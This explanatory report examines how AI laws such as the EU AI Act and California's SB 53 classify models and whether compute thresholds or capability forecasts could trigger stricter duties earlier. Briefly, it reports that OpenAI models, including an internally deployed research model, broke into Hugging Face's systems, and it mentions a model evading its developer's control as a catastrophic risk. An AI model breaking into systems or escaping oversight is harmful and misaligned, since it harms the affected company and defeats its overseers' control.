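# Using forecasts of AI capabilities to decide when stricter regulation applies

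## How AI laws classify models and uses, and what moves them into a stricter class

AI laws sort models and uses into classes and attach heavier duties to some of them. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has one stricter class for the most capable general-purpose models and another for sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to the companies that train the largest models. Both laws have rules on when the heavier duties begin, but AI systems can gain abilities faster than legislators can revise such rules. This raises the question of whether regulators could use forecasts of AI capabilities to move a model or use into a stricter class before a dangerous ability appears.

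Suppose a company plans in January to train a new language model from March to June and release it in September. Its earlier models could explain known flaws in software. The new one may be able to find unknown flaws and write working attacks on them, though nobody can be certain until the model exists. A regulator could impose heavier duties in January based on the plan, in June based on test results, or in the autumn after the first break-in using the model. Acting in January leaves the most time to prepare safeguards but relies on the least evidence.

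Reclassification means moving a model or use into a different legal class, either directly or by redrawing the class boundary. A trigger is a condition, stated in advance, that starts a reclassification or a review once a model meets it. Lead time is the time between a usable warning and when the capability can cause harm. If no one can misuse the model before its release, a warning in January gives eight months of lead time and a warning in June gives about three. A false alarm occurs when a trigger fires and no dangerous capability follows, and a miss occurs when a dangerous capability arrives and the trigger has not fired.

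Regulators can use several signals to decide when stricter rules apply. One is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Another is a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates a model's error or score to its compute, size or data, which analysts can use to extrapolate from small models to large ones. Regulators can also ask experts for forecasts, or wait for an evaluation, which is a test of what the model can do. They would then compare the forecast or test result with a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which stricter duties or safeguards begin. Test results depend heavily on elicitation, the prompting, tools and further training that testers use to bring out the most a model can do. Testers may also watch for a precursor, a measurable ability or internal change that they expect to appear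 before the dangerous ability itself. These signals should all warn of capability emergence, the appearance in larger or newer models of an ability that earlier models lacked, whether or not anyone could have predicted it.

### Placing a model and redrawing a class

Regulators can move a single model or use into an existing class, or they can change the class's boundary. For example, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can decide that a company's new model belongs in the class of most capable models. It can also change the amount of compute at which that class begins, which reclassifies every model between the old and new thresholds at once.

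Deciding which class a model belongs in requires a forecast about that model, usually some months ahead, and the developer holds most of the evidence. A forecast used to change the boundaries of a class must cover the whole field. It must also look further ahead, because the Commission first has to adopt a delegated act, which is a rule that amends parts of an EU law under powers granted by that law. A company can contest an error in how its own model is classified, but an error in the boundary affects everyone until the next amendment.

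### The EU's class for the most capable models

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation amending the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). It postponed the rules on high-risk uses and added new prohibitions, but did not change Articles 51 and 52, which govern the class of the most capable models.

Only a general-purpose AI model can enter that class. Article 3, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines this as a model that shows significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can go into many downstream products. The definition contains no number, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an indicative criterion. Under it, a model is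 general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or generate images or video from text. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP solely to transcribe speech exceeds that compute figure but falls outside the definition because it can do only a narrow set of tasks. The guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

The current text in the European Commission's *Article 51* gives two ways for a general-purpose AI model to be classified as having systemic risk. Either the model has "high impact capabilities", assessed with appropriate technical tools, including indicators and benchmarks, or the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. A model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) is presumed to have high-impact capabilities unless its provider shows otherwise.

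Under the Act's definition, a model has high-impact capabilities if it is at least as capable as the best general-purpose models on record. The definition doesn't list dangerous abilities. This matters for forecasting because the standard rises whenever a developer releases a better model. In the example, the capability test would classify the new model by how it compares with the best models at the time, not by its skill at writing attacks. Danger is covered in the separate definition of systemic risk, which includes harm that has occurred or is "reasonably foreseeable" to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, to public security or to society at large, if that harm can spread at scale.

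The European Commission's *Recital 111*, in the Act's preamble, explains the reasoning behind the compute threshold. It describes training compute as one of the relevant approximations for capability when the Act entered into force, and the count includes pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. It also says that thresholds and benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and associated systemic risk. The 10^25 threshold is therefore already a kind of forecast. Legislators predicted once, about models they had not seen, that a model trained with this much compute would probably be among the most capable.

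Any fixed line will miss some capable models and catch some harmless ones, and the Act has a remedy for each error. The Commission can designate a model that falls below the line, either on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. The panel is a group of 60 independent experts who support the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It can alert the Office to a systemic risk or to a concrete, identifiable one, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, an unofficial guide to the Act. The panel has had little time to use this power. In late July 2026, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced that the panel had recently held its first meeting. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* dates the second regular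 meeting to 23 November.

The Commission must weigh the criteria in Annex XIII when it designates a model. The list in Prighter's *Annex XIII* starts with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, the training compute (or a stand-in such as estimated cost, time or energy) and the model's kinds of input and output. Recital 111 also mentions the number of business and end users, the model's autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can access. A developer can settle some of these before training starts. User numbers exist only after release, so a designation that relies on them provides no lead time.

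Article 52 contains the remedy for false alarms, along with the rest of the procedure. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 52*, it runs as follows:

1. The provider notifies the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the capability condition, or after "it becomes known that it will be met".
2. With the notice, the provider may argue that its model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, presents no systemic risk. The burden of proof lies with the provider.
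3. If the arguments fall short, the Commission rejects them and the model counts as one with systemic risk.
4. If the provider never sends a notice and the Commission learns of the model by other means, the Commission may designate it.
5. A provider whose model the Commission has designated may request a reassessment after six months at the earliest, and must bring objective, detailed and new reasons.

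The Commission must also publish a list of the models in the class and keep it up to date.

The second half of the first step means the process can begin before the model is finished. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 112* explains that training takes considerable planning, including allocating compute in advance, so a provider can know before training ends whether its model will reach the threshold. Training compute is typically proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples, and the developer chooses both. Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable* advises providers to estimate the total before they start a large training run and to notify the Commission if the estimate reaches the threshold. If the company in the example decides in January on a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, its two weeks begin then, five months before anyone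 can test the finished model. Early notice matters most for models that a developer plans to release openly, because providers may find it harder to put the necessary measures in place after release.

Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces the four duties that Article 55 places on providers of systemic-risk models. They must evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing, assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure against cyberattack. Providers of openly released models in this class also lose their exemption from certain documentation duties. The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* (2026) lists the Office's powers, which include demanding access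 to a model for evaluation, requiring mitigation measures and fining a provider up to 3% of its global annual turnover. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of systemic-risk models.

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity on a model before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service, but it is unclear how this exclusion applies to a model that a company uses only in-house. This became a practical question in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's report, the model with the broadest confirmed role was a research model that the company had deployed only internally. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be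 Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) argues that models never released to the public may still fall under the Act. Whether or not they do, the incident shortens the lead time in the example. If harm can begin as soon as staff start using the model in June, a January warning gives five months instead of eight, and a warning from June's test results may give none.

### The EU's list of high-risk uses

The other stricter class, high-risk systems, depends on what people use AI for. Article 6 (in the July 2026 wording reproduced in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*) has one branch for products and one for listed uses. On the product branch, a system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a safety component of a product under certain EU product laws, or be such a product itself, and the product must require a third-party conformity assessment. The Omnibus narrowed this branch,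 so a system that serves only user assistance, convenience, quality control or similar ends no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

Annex III groups the listed uses into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Each area has its own entries, and those under employment, for instance, include systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates. A provider can exempt its system from the class if the system poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares an assessment that a person will make. The provider must document that judgement and register the system. Systems that profile individuals never qualify for this exemption.

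Whether a system is high-risk depends on the purpose its provider intends. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems* reports that, under the European Commission's draft, a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it, and human oversight does not take it out of that class. The Commission consulted on the draft until 23 July 2026, according to its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, and the duties for high-risk systems will not apply until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

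Capability therefore has almost no direct effect on whether a system falls in this class. A simple statistical model and the strongest language model on the market both belong to it if their makers intend them to rank job applicants. If a new model makes an unlisted use both possible and dangerous, that use stays in the lighter class until the Commission amends Annex III.

Article 7 governs such additions. The new use must fall within one of the eight areas and carry a risk at least as great as that of the uses already there. Among other criteria, the Commission considers how autonomously the system acts, how far people have used it or are "likely" to use it, and whether its use has already caused harm or raised significant concerns about the likelihood of harm, as shown for example by reports to national authorities. These criteria leave some room for forecasts, mostly of adoption and harm.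 The standard for changing the exemptions is stricter and requires "concrete and reliable evidence". To widen an exemption, the Commission must have such evidence that harmless systems of the relevant type already exist, which no forecast can supply. To delete one, it must have such evidence that the deletion is necessary to maintain the level of protection, and a well-supported forecast might count towards that.

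### California, New York and Illinois

SB 53 classifies companies. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Center Forward, 2026). It covers "frontier developers", which train models with more than 10^26 FLOP, and adds transparency duties for those with combined annual revenue above $500 million (Master of Something, *The AI Regulation Map*). The definition also covers a company that has begun training a model and intends to use that much compute.

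California's compute threshold is ten times the EU's. The example company, with its training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, would have to notify the Commission but would have no obligations under the California law. If its next model required 2 × 10^26 FLOP, the company would become a frontier developer on the day training began, regardless of later test results. Its revenue of $400 million would keep it in the lighter tier.

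Neither number measures a model's ability. Ability enters through SB 53's definition of "catastrophic risk", which The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* describes as serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. The definition includes cases where a model evades its developer's control. It affects what covered developers must assess and disclose, but not which developers the law covers. SB 53 also gives no regulator the Commission's power to designate a model that falls below the threshold.

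New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow a similar pattern. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that all three state laws share a core of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The Illinois law, signed on 6 July 2026, also requires an independent third party to audit a developer's safety practices. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) describes this requirement as unique in the United States.

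A false alarm does more damage when it triggers heavier duties. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, much of SB 53 codifies what the major companies already claim to do, so applying it to a developer whose model turns out to be harmless does limited damage. An outside audit is a greater burden, and a duty to withhold a model from the market would be greater still. A regulator can therefore reasonably accept weaker evidence for light duties than for heavy ones.

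### Facts, plans and forecasts

The table sorts these provisions by what they rest on.

| Provision | What starts the duty or the move | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Article 51, capability test | Technical tools show abilities that match the most advanced models | Observed fact |
| Article 51, compute presumption | Training compute has passed 10^25 FLOP | Observed fact |
| Article 52, early notice | The provider knows that its model will meet the condition | Developer's plan |
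| Articles 51 and 52, designation | The Commission finds equivalent capabilities or impact, sometimes after an alert from the scientific panel | Observed facts and expert judgement |
| Article 6 and Annex III | The provider intends the system for a listed use | Developer's plan |
| Article 7, additions to Annex III | The Commission finds an equivalent or greater risk within a listed area | Past harm, reported concerns and likely use |
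| SB 53, frontier developer | The company has used more than 10^26 FLOP, or has begun training and intends to | Observed fact or developer's plan |
| SB 53, additional duties | The developer's annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Observed fact |

No row is based on a forecast of capability, although Article 52 comes close. Its early-notice duty covers the whole capability condition in Article 51, and passing the compute threshold only creates a presumption that a model meets that condition. On a literal reading, a provider would also have to notify the Commission if it knew, from its smaller models or any other source, that the finished model would match the most advanced ones. The Commission's summary of the duty fits this reading, since providers must give notice when they "know they are developing one of the most advanced models".

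The provision is not a full forecast trigger, for two reasons. First, the early date applies only to the notice, while Article 51 uses the present tense and classifies a model that "meets" one of its conditions. Second, early notice requires knowledge that the model will meet a condition. A compute budget can provide that knowledge, because the developer sets the budget, but a prediction that the model has a 60% chance of matching its best competitors does not. The EU's Code of Practice, which most of the relevant providers have signed, does require capability forecasts, but only from providers whose models are already in the stricter class.

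## Training compute as an early trigger

Legislators in both the EU and California wrote a training compute threshold into law, although their concern is what a model can do. Compute is attractive as a trigger mainly because developers settle a run's compute budget before anyone can test the model. Developers also track compute for their own purposes. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) points out that compute correlates with capabilities and potential risks and is easier to quantify than other inputs to AI development.

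Large amounts of compute are expensive, so few companies cross a high threshold by accident. Suppose one chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, a plausible rate for Nvidia's H100, and rents for $2 an hour. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would then take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. A run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford.

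The 10^26 threshold is older than SB 53. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* traces the high compute thresholds in US bills to Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in 2023. In Kumar and Manning's model, no released AI system exceeds 10^26 even at the end of 2024, so the threshold initially covered only future systems.

### Estimating a run before it starts

For a standard language model, a developer can estimate the total with a short formula:

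training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it trains on. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Processing the token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards through the network to calculate how each parameter should change takes about four more.

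Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is 3.6 times the EU's threshold and 36% of California's. A model of this size would pass the EU's threshold after about 4.2 trillion tokens and California's after about 42 trillion.

The estimate can be badly wrong if the regulator uses the wrong parameter count. Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only part of the network, so the formula should count only the parameters active for each token. Two models with the same advertised size can therefore fall on opposite sides of the EU's threshold. If one eighth of the 400 billion parameters are active, training on the same 15 trillion tokens takes only 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the threshold.

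### How many models pass each threshold

Kumar and Manning forecast the number of released models above each threshold up to 2028. They project the total compute available for AI, assume what share of it goes into training released models, and then divide that share among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023. They ran this model 1,000 times with varying assumptions. The table gives their medians, with 90% intervals in brackets, for the total number of models released by the end of each year.

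| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

In April 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, counted about 30 publicly available models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and two trained with more than 10^26.

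The forecast's close fit to past data is weaker evidence of its accuracy than it seems. Its intervals contain every observed count from 2020 to 2023, but the forecast was also built using data from those years. It gives 23 AI models above 10^25 FLOP for the end of 2024, against 24 in Epoch's data, but only after Kumar and Manning set the size of that year's largest model to the recorded value.

Kumar and Manning's forecast depends heavily on how fast the supply of compute grows. They assume that compute for AI workloads grows 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of two estimates. The lower estimate, 3.4-fold, combines 2.25-fold growth in available computing capacity with a rising share of that capacity going to AI. Capacity has since grown faster, by about 3.3-fold a year from 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. On that evidence alone, the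 forecast may be too low. Its database also leaves out less prominent models, which lowers the medians further.

These counts cover models worldwide, and some will never reach the EU market or will fall outside the legal definition of a general-purpose model, but they still give an idea of the workload. In the median forecast, 48 models would pass 10^25 FLOP in 2028 alone, almost one a week.

Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold that moves with the largest training run so far. A threshold covering every new model within a factor of ten of that run would include a median of about 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, which is steady enough for a regulator to plan its staffing around. But a moving threshold would release a model from the stricter class once a competitor trained a large enough one, even though the first model had become no safer.

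### Efficiency gains and a fixed threshold

The compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls as developers find better training methods, model designs and data, so a fixed compute threshold corresponds to a higher level of ability over time. If the compute needed falls by a factor r each year, an ability that takes C today will take C / r^t after t years. With a threefold fall each year, an ability that needs 10^26 FLOP now will need 10^26 / 9, or about 1.1 × 10^25, in two years. By then, a model trained with far less compute than the threshold in California's law could match one that only just qualifies today.

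| Yearly fall in compute needed | Needed after one year | Needed after two years | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 3.3 years |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 years |
| 5-fold | 2 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^24 | 1.4 years |
| 10-fold | 10^25 | 10^24 | 1 year |

The threefold rate is an assumption, and the evidence from late 2026 does not provide a firm number to replace it. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, after the first and longest stage of training. On OpenAI's measure, it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. More compute and better methods both lower the loss, so the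 faster fall does not show how quickly efficiency is improving, but it does make rates estimated from earlier years an unreliable guide.

One informal estimate happens to match the assumption. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, guesses in the thread under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that methods new in 2026 make training about three times as efficient. He is an outsider guessing about secret methods, and his estimate covers only one batch of improvements. Similar gains may not come every year.

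Algorithmic efficiency may not improve at a single rate. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In a hypothetical example, a design saves 10% of compute at 10^20 FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25 FLOP. A regulator who measured efficiency in small training runs would then underestimate the gain in the large runs that matter.

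As training budgets grow, more models pass the fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and many of them are no longer among the best. This is a reason to raise the threshold, especially in the EU, where the stricter rules are meant for models that match the most advanced ones. But as efficiency improves, dangerous abilities become possible with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. Whoever conducts California's scheduled review or the EU's delayed update will have to decide which of these problems to correct.

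### Reinforcement learning, distillation and run-time compute

The formula also assumes that developers build a model's abilities mainly through pretraining, which means training it on a large body of text. They now follow pretraining with a great deal of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training software strengthens whatever led to success. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) stresses that pretraining loss leaves out everything reinforcement learning adds. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, was responding to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist that AI companies use loss to set common limits on their models.

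Among the OpenAI models Kaplan uses as examples, GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a general measure of capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the article. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, compared with o3's 149. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with o3, whose losses were also about equal, and attributes much of the 22-point gap to reinforcement learning. These figures concern loss, but they are also evidence against using pretraining compute as a trigger, because if two base models are equally good, an estimate of the compute used to train them can't show which one will end up far more capable.

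Both laws count more than pretraining, and California's total includes reinforcement learning. Adding the later stages may still change the total very little. During reinforcement learning, generating each token of an attempt takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six more. For the model with 400 billion parameters, two trillion such tokens would add 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP. This would raise the total by 18%, from 3.6 × 10^25 to about 4.2 × 10^25, regardless of how much the model's abilities changed.

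Reinforcement learning also makes the early warning less reliable. A developer can continue it as long as the results improve, so the January budget no longer fixes the final total. A model planned at 9 × 10^24 FLOP could pass the EU's threshold a few weeks before release, and the provider's notice would give almost no lead time.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on text generated by a larger "teacher", creates a bigger gap between compute and ability. Suppose a student with 30 billion parameters trains on 10 trillion tokens, two trillion of them generated by the 400-billion-parameter model above. Training the student takes 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and generating the synthetic text takes another 1.6 × 10^24. The total of 3.4 × 10^24 is about a third of the EU's threshold, even though the student has learned from a model that took ten times as much compute. Counting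 the compute used to train the teacher would close the gap, but a company that distils a competitor's model cannot know that number.

The training total excludes compute used when people run the model. The 400-billion-parameter model needs about 8 × 10^14 operations to write a 1,000-token answer. If it reasons for a million tokens first, it needs about 1,000 times as many and may solve problems that it would otherwise fail, but its legal class stays the same. A developer can add this extra reasoning after release. Kumar and Manning assume that training released models takes 40% of AI compute in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in the two years after, so a growing share would go to uses that do not count toward the thresholds.

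### What Anthropic disclosed

In December 2026 a leading developer gave direct evidence that AI capability has become less closely tied to training compute. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on 4 December that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 FLOP. backslashN relays a clarification that this figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the statement, adds that the models below this level included ones that advanced the frontier of capabilities, and that some used considerably less compute. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and said that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Claude models take.

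McCandlish gave no totals for individual models, and "most" allows for exceptions, which may be the strongest models. Nesov thinks the statement is consistent with Anthropic's top models, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, having been trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. If so, the threshold still covers the best models but misses those just behind them. Nesov also suspects that one of the smaller models, Claude Opus 4.8, may owe part of its ability to distillation from Mythos.

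Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, since the disclosure supports a lower threshold that it was already proposing. But the statement is more credible because the lower threshold would bring more of Anthropic's own models under regulation, and because McCandlish acknowledged that publishing the figure hurts Anthropic competitively. McCandlish also said that reliance on 10^26 FLOP had left the break-in at Hugging Face outside the scope of regulation. This claim is weaker, because the incident involved OpenAI's models and McCandlish said that Anthropic has no access to other developers' training data.

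California's SB 53 classifies companies, so it would still cover Anthropic if just one of its models had passed the threshold. A competitor with equally efficient methods but no model above the threshold would not be covered. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so the Commission would presume that many of the same models have high-impact capabilities.

The statement also weakens confidence in outside counts of models above a compute threshold. AI companies usually keep their training compute secret, so only they, or a regulator with access to their records, can count reliably. Databases have to rely on estimates for many leading models. Nesov estimated that the initial training of the Claude Opus 4 series used 3 × 10^26 FLOP, then lowered the estimate after the disclosure. If Epoch's estimates for closed models are also too high, fewer models have passed 10^26 FLOP than its database indicates.

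Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion. At the rental price assumed earlier, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about 1.4% of that. The rest pays for serving customers, experiments and other work, which a threshold for single models does not count.

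### The dispute over 10^25

Anthropic had proposed the lower threshold in June 2026, in a framework for federal legislation. The framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development (Anthropic, 2026). Their duties would be much heavier than under SB 53. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for mandatory testing, independent evaluation and government authority to block a dangerous model. In an essay with the same title, Dario Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, compares this to how regulators certify aircraft.

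A draft bill by Anthropic then circulated in Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reports that the bill would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates objected that this would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised a revision.

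David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, criticised the bill as too broad. In a 17 October post included in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he said some of its ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies" but predicted that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. On 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he argued that the proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 associated with leading models, and that large companies can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones.

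Sacks is right that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP alone would cover small companies. A training run of that size costs perhaps $14 million, and Kumar and Manning expect the number of models above the threshold to double between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028. The hundredfold gap Sacks cites between these companies and the best models is less persuasive, because it measures compute rather than capability. McCandlish says some frontier models used less than 10^26 FLOP, which is less than ten times the proposed threshold. A company slightly above 10^25 FLOP with good methods may be closer to the best models than Sacks's comparison implies.

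The argument about small companies also has to account for the financial tests in the June framework. The company in the running example, which has a training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP and revenue of $400 million, would fall outside Anthropic's rules unless it spent more than $1 billion on research and development. Cesar Fernandez, who leads Anthropic's relations with state and local governments, told WIRED that it was hard to imagine a start-up meeting the revenue threshold. WIRED replied that a handful arguably could, because a competitive model now requires billions of dollars. That is far fewer than most of Silicon Valley, but Sacks did say "eventually", and a fixed dollar threshold will cover more companies as the industry grows.

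The financial tests reduce false alarms among small companies, but they also miss dangerous models from those companies, since a model's ability to write attacks on software does not depend on its owner's revenue. If the example company's model turned out to be dangerous, Anthropic's rules would have exempted it for a reason unrelated to the danger. The tests make sense if nearly all dangerous models come from rich companies, which becomes less likely as training gets cheaper.

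### Misses, false alarms and the case for a first filter

By Kumar and Manning's median estimates, about 50 models will lie between the 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP thresholds at the end of 2026. If five of them could cause serious harm, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP would prevent five misses and create about 45 false alarms. That many false alarms would be reasonable for light duties such as notification and testing, but not for a mandatory audit and a wait for permission to release.

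Many defenders of compute thresholds want them only as a first filter. Kumar and Manning cite Heim and Koessler's argument that compute can be used to identify the models that deserve a closer look. On this view, a model that exceeds the threshold should face light duties and an examination, and the results should decide whether heavier duties follow. The threshold can then be low, because a false alarm leads only to light duties and an examination, while a miss means that nobody examines the model. By the same reasoning, 10^25 FLOP is a better filter than 10^26, but neither figure can justify blocking a release.

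Compute also compares well with the other measures available this early. Kaplan warns that a developer could easily make its pretraining loss look worse, without weakening the model, to avoid a limit based on loss. To stay under a compute threshold, it would have to train with less compute, improve its methods or falsify its records. Kaplan also expects that limits on pretraining alone would push companies towards reinforcement learning, where the risk of unintended behaviour may be greater. Counting the compute used for reinforcement learning towards the threshold gives them less reason to shift.

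McCandlish's position is compatible with this. According to IT之家, McCandlish still regards compute as an important foundation of AI development but wants regulators to also consider models' actual capabilities and the speed of AI-assisted research. Anthropic also says in its framework that dangerous models may need less compute over time, and that a capability threshold might then make sense.

The EU's rules come closer to a first filter than California's do, because the Commission can correct for both the models that the compute threshold wrongly includes and those it misses. SB 53 allows no such corrections, so its threshold has to be right on its own, which is difficult. To catch the distilled student, for example, legislators would have to lower the threshold to about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which would also cover every other model above that figure. The Commission could designate the student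 alone, provided that someone had noticed what it could do.

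## Extrapolating performance from smaller models and past trends

Compute measures the size of a training run, but forecasting the model's capabilities requires relating compute to performance, using data from either smaller models or earlier ones. Developers do this to plan their training budgets. They usually use a formula to predict the model's pretraining loss from its compute, then a curve to convert that loss into a score on a particular task.

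### From compute to loss

In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) explains how to calculate pretraining loss. The model assigns a probability to each token in a text it has not seen, before seeing that token, and the loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. A token given a probability of 50% contributes 0.69, and one given 1% contributes 4.6.

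For models trained in the same way, loss falls with compute along a power law:

L(C) = L∞ + aC^(−b)

Here L(C) is the loss of a model trained with C FLOP. L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, since no model can predict text perfectly. The other term, aC^(−b), is the part of the loss that more compute can remove. The constant a sets its size, and the exponent b sets how quickly it shrinks as compute grows. If b is 0.15, a hundredfold increase in compute halves this term.

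The company in the running example could use this formula in January to forecast the loss of its main run, which starts in March. Suppose it trains three small models, with 3 × 10^21, 3 × 10^22 and 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and measures losses of 2.10, 1.98 and 1.90. If L∞ is 1.70, the removable part of the loss is 0.40 for the smallest model and 0.20 for the largest. Another hundredfold increase in compute, to the planned 3 × 10^25 FLOP, halves it again to 0.10, so the predicted loss is 1.80. At $2 per chip-hour, the three small runs cost about $470,000, roughly 1% of the cost of the full run.

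The formula contains only compute, although loss depends separately on the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the fuller law, which in simpler notation is:

L(N, D) = L∞ + A/N^α + B/D^β

Compute is proportional to N × D, so a developer with a fixed compute budget can train a larger model only by using less data. At the best split, the last two terms combine into a single power of C, with b = αβ / (α + β). If α and β are both 0.3, b is 0.15. Many developers instead train a smaller model on more text, because smaller models are cheaper to run. Such a model has a higher loss than L(C) predicts for its compute.

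### From loss to a task score

To turn a loss into a score, forecasters fit an S-shaped curve to the results of existing models:

S(L) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

S is the share of tasks the model solves, L₀ is the loss at which it solves half of them, and k is the steepness of the curve. S stays near zero while the loss is high, climbs quickly around L₀ and levels off near 100%.

Suppose the tasks are to write working attacks on software, with L₀ = 1.80 and k = 40. The largest of the three small models, with a loss of 1.90, would solve about 2% of the tasks, and the planned model would solve 50%. But that forecast depends on L∞, which nobody can observe. The table compares three assumptions about L∞. Under each assumption, the curve passes exactly through the losses of the smallest and largest test runs.

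| Assumed L∞ | Exponent b | Loss at 3 × 10^22 FLOP | Predicted loss at 3 × 10^25 FLOP | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.60 | 0.11 | 1.987 | 1.780 | 69% |
| 1.70 | 0.15 | 1.983 | 1.800 | 50% |
| 1.80 | 0.24 | 1.973 | 1.833 | 21% |

At the middle run, the curves differ by at most 0.014, which slightly imperfect tuning could hide. At the full run, they differ by 0.053, or about 3% of the loss, and the predicted scores range from 21% to 69%. If the regulator had set a capability threshold at 40%, whether the forecast crossed it would depend on the choice of L∞.

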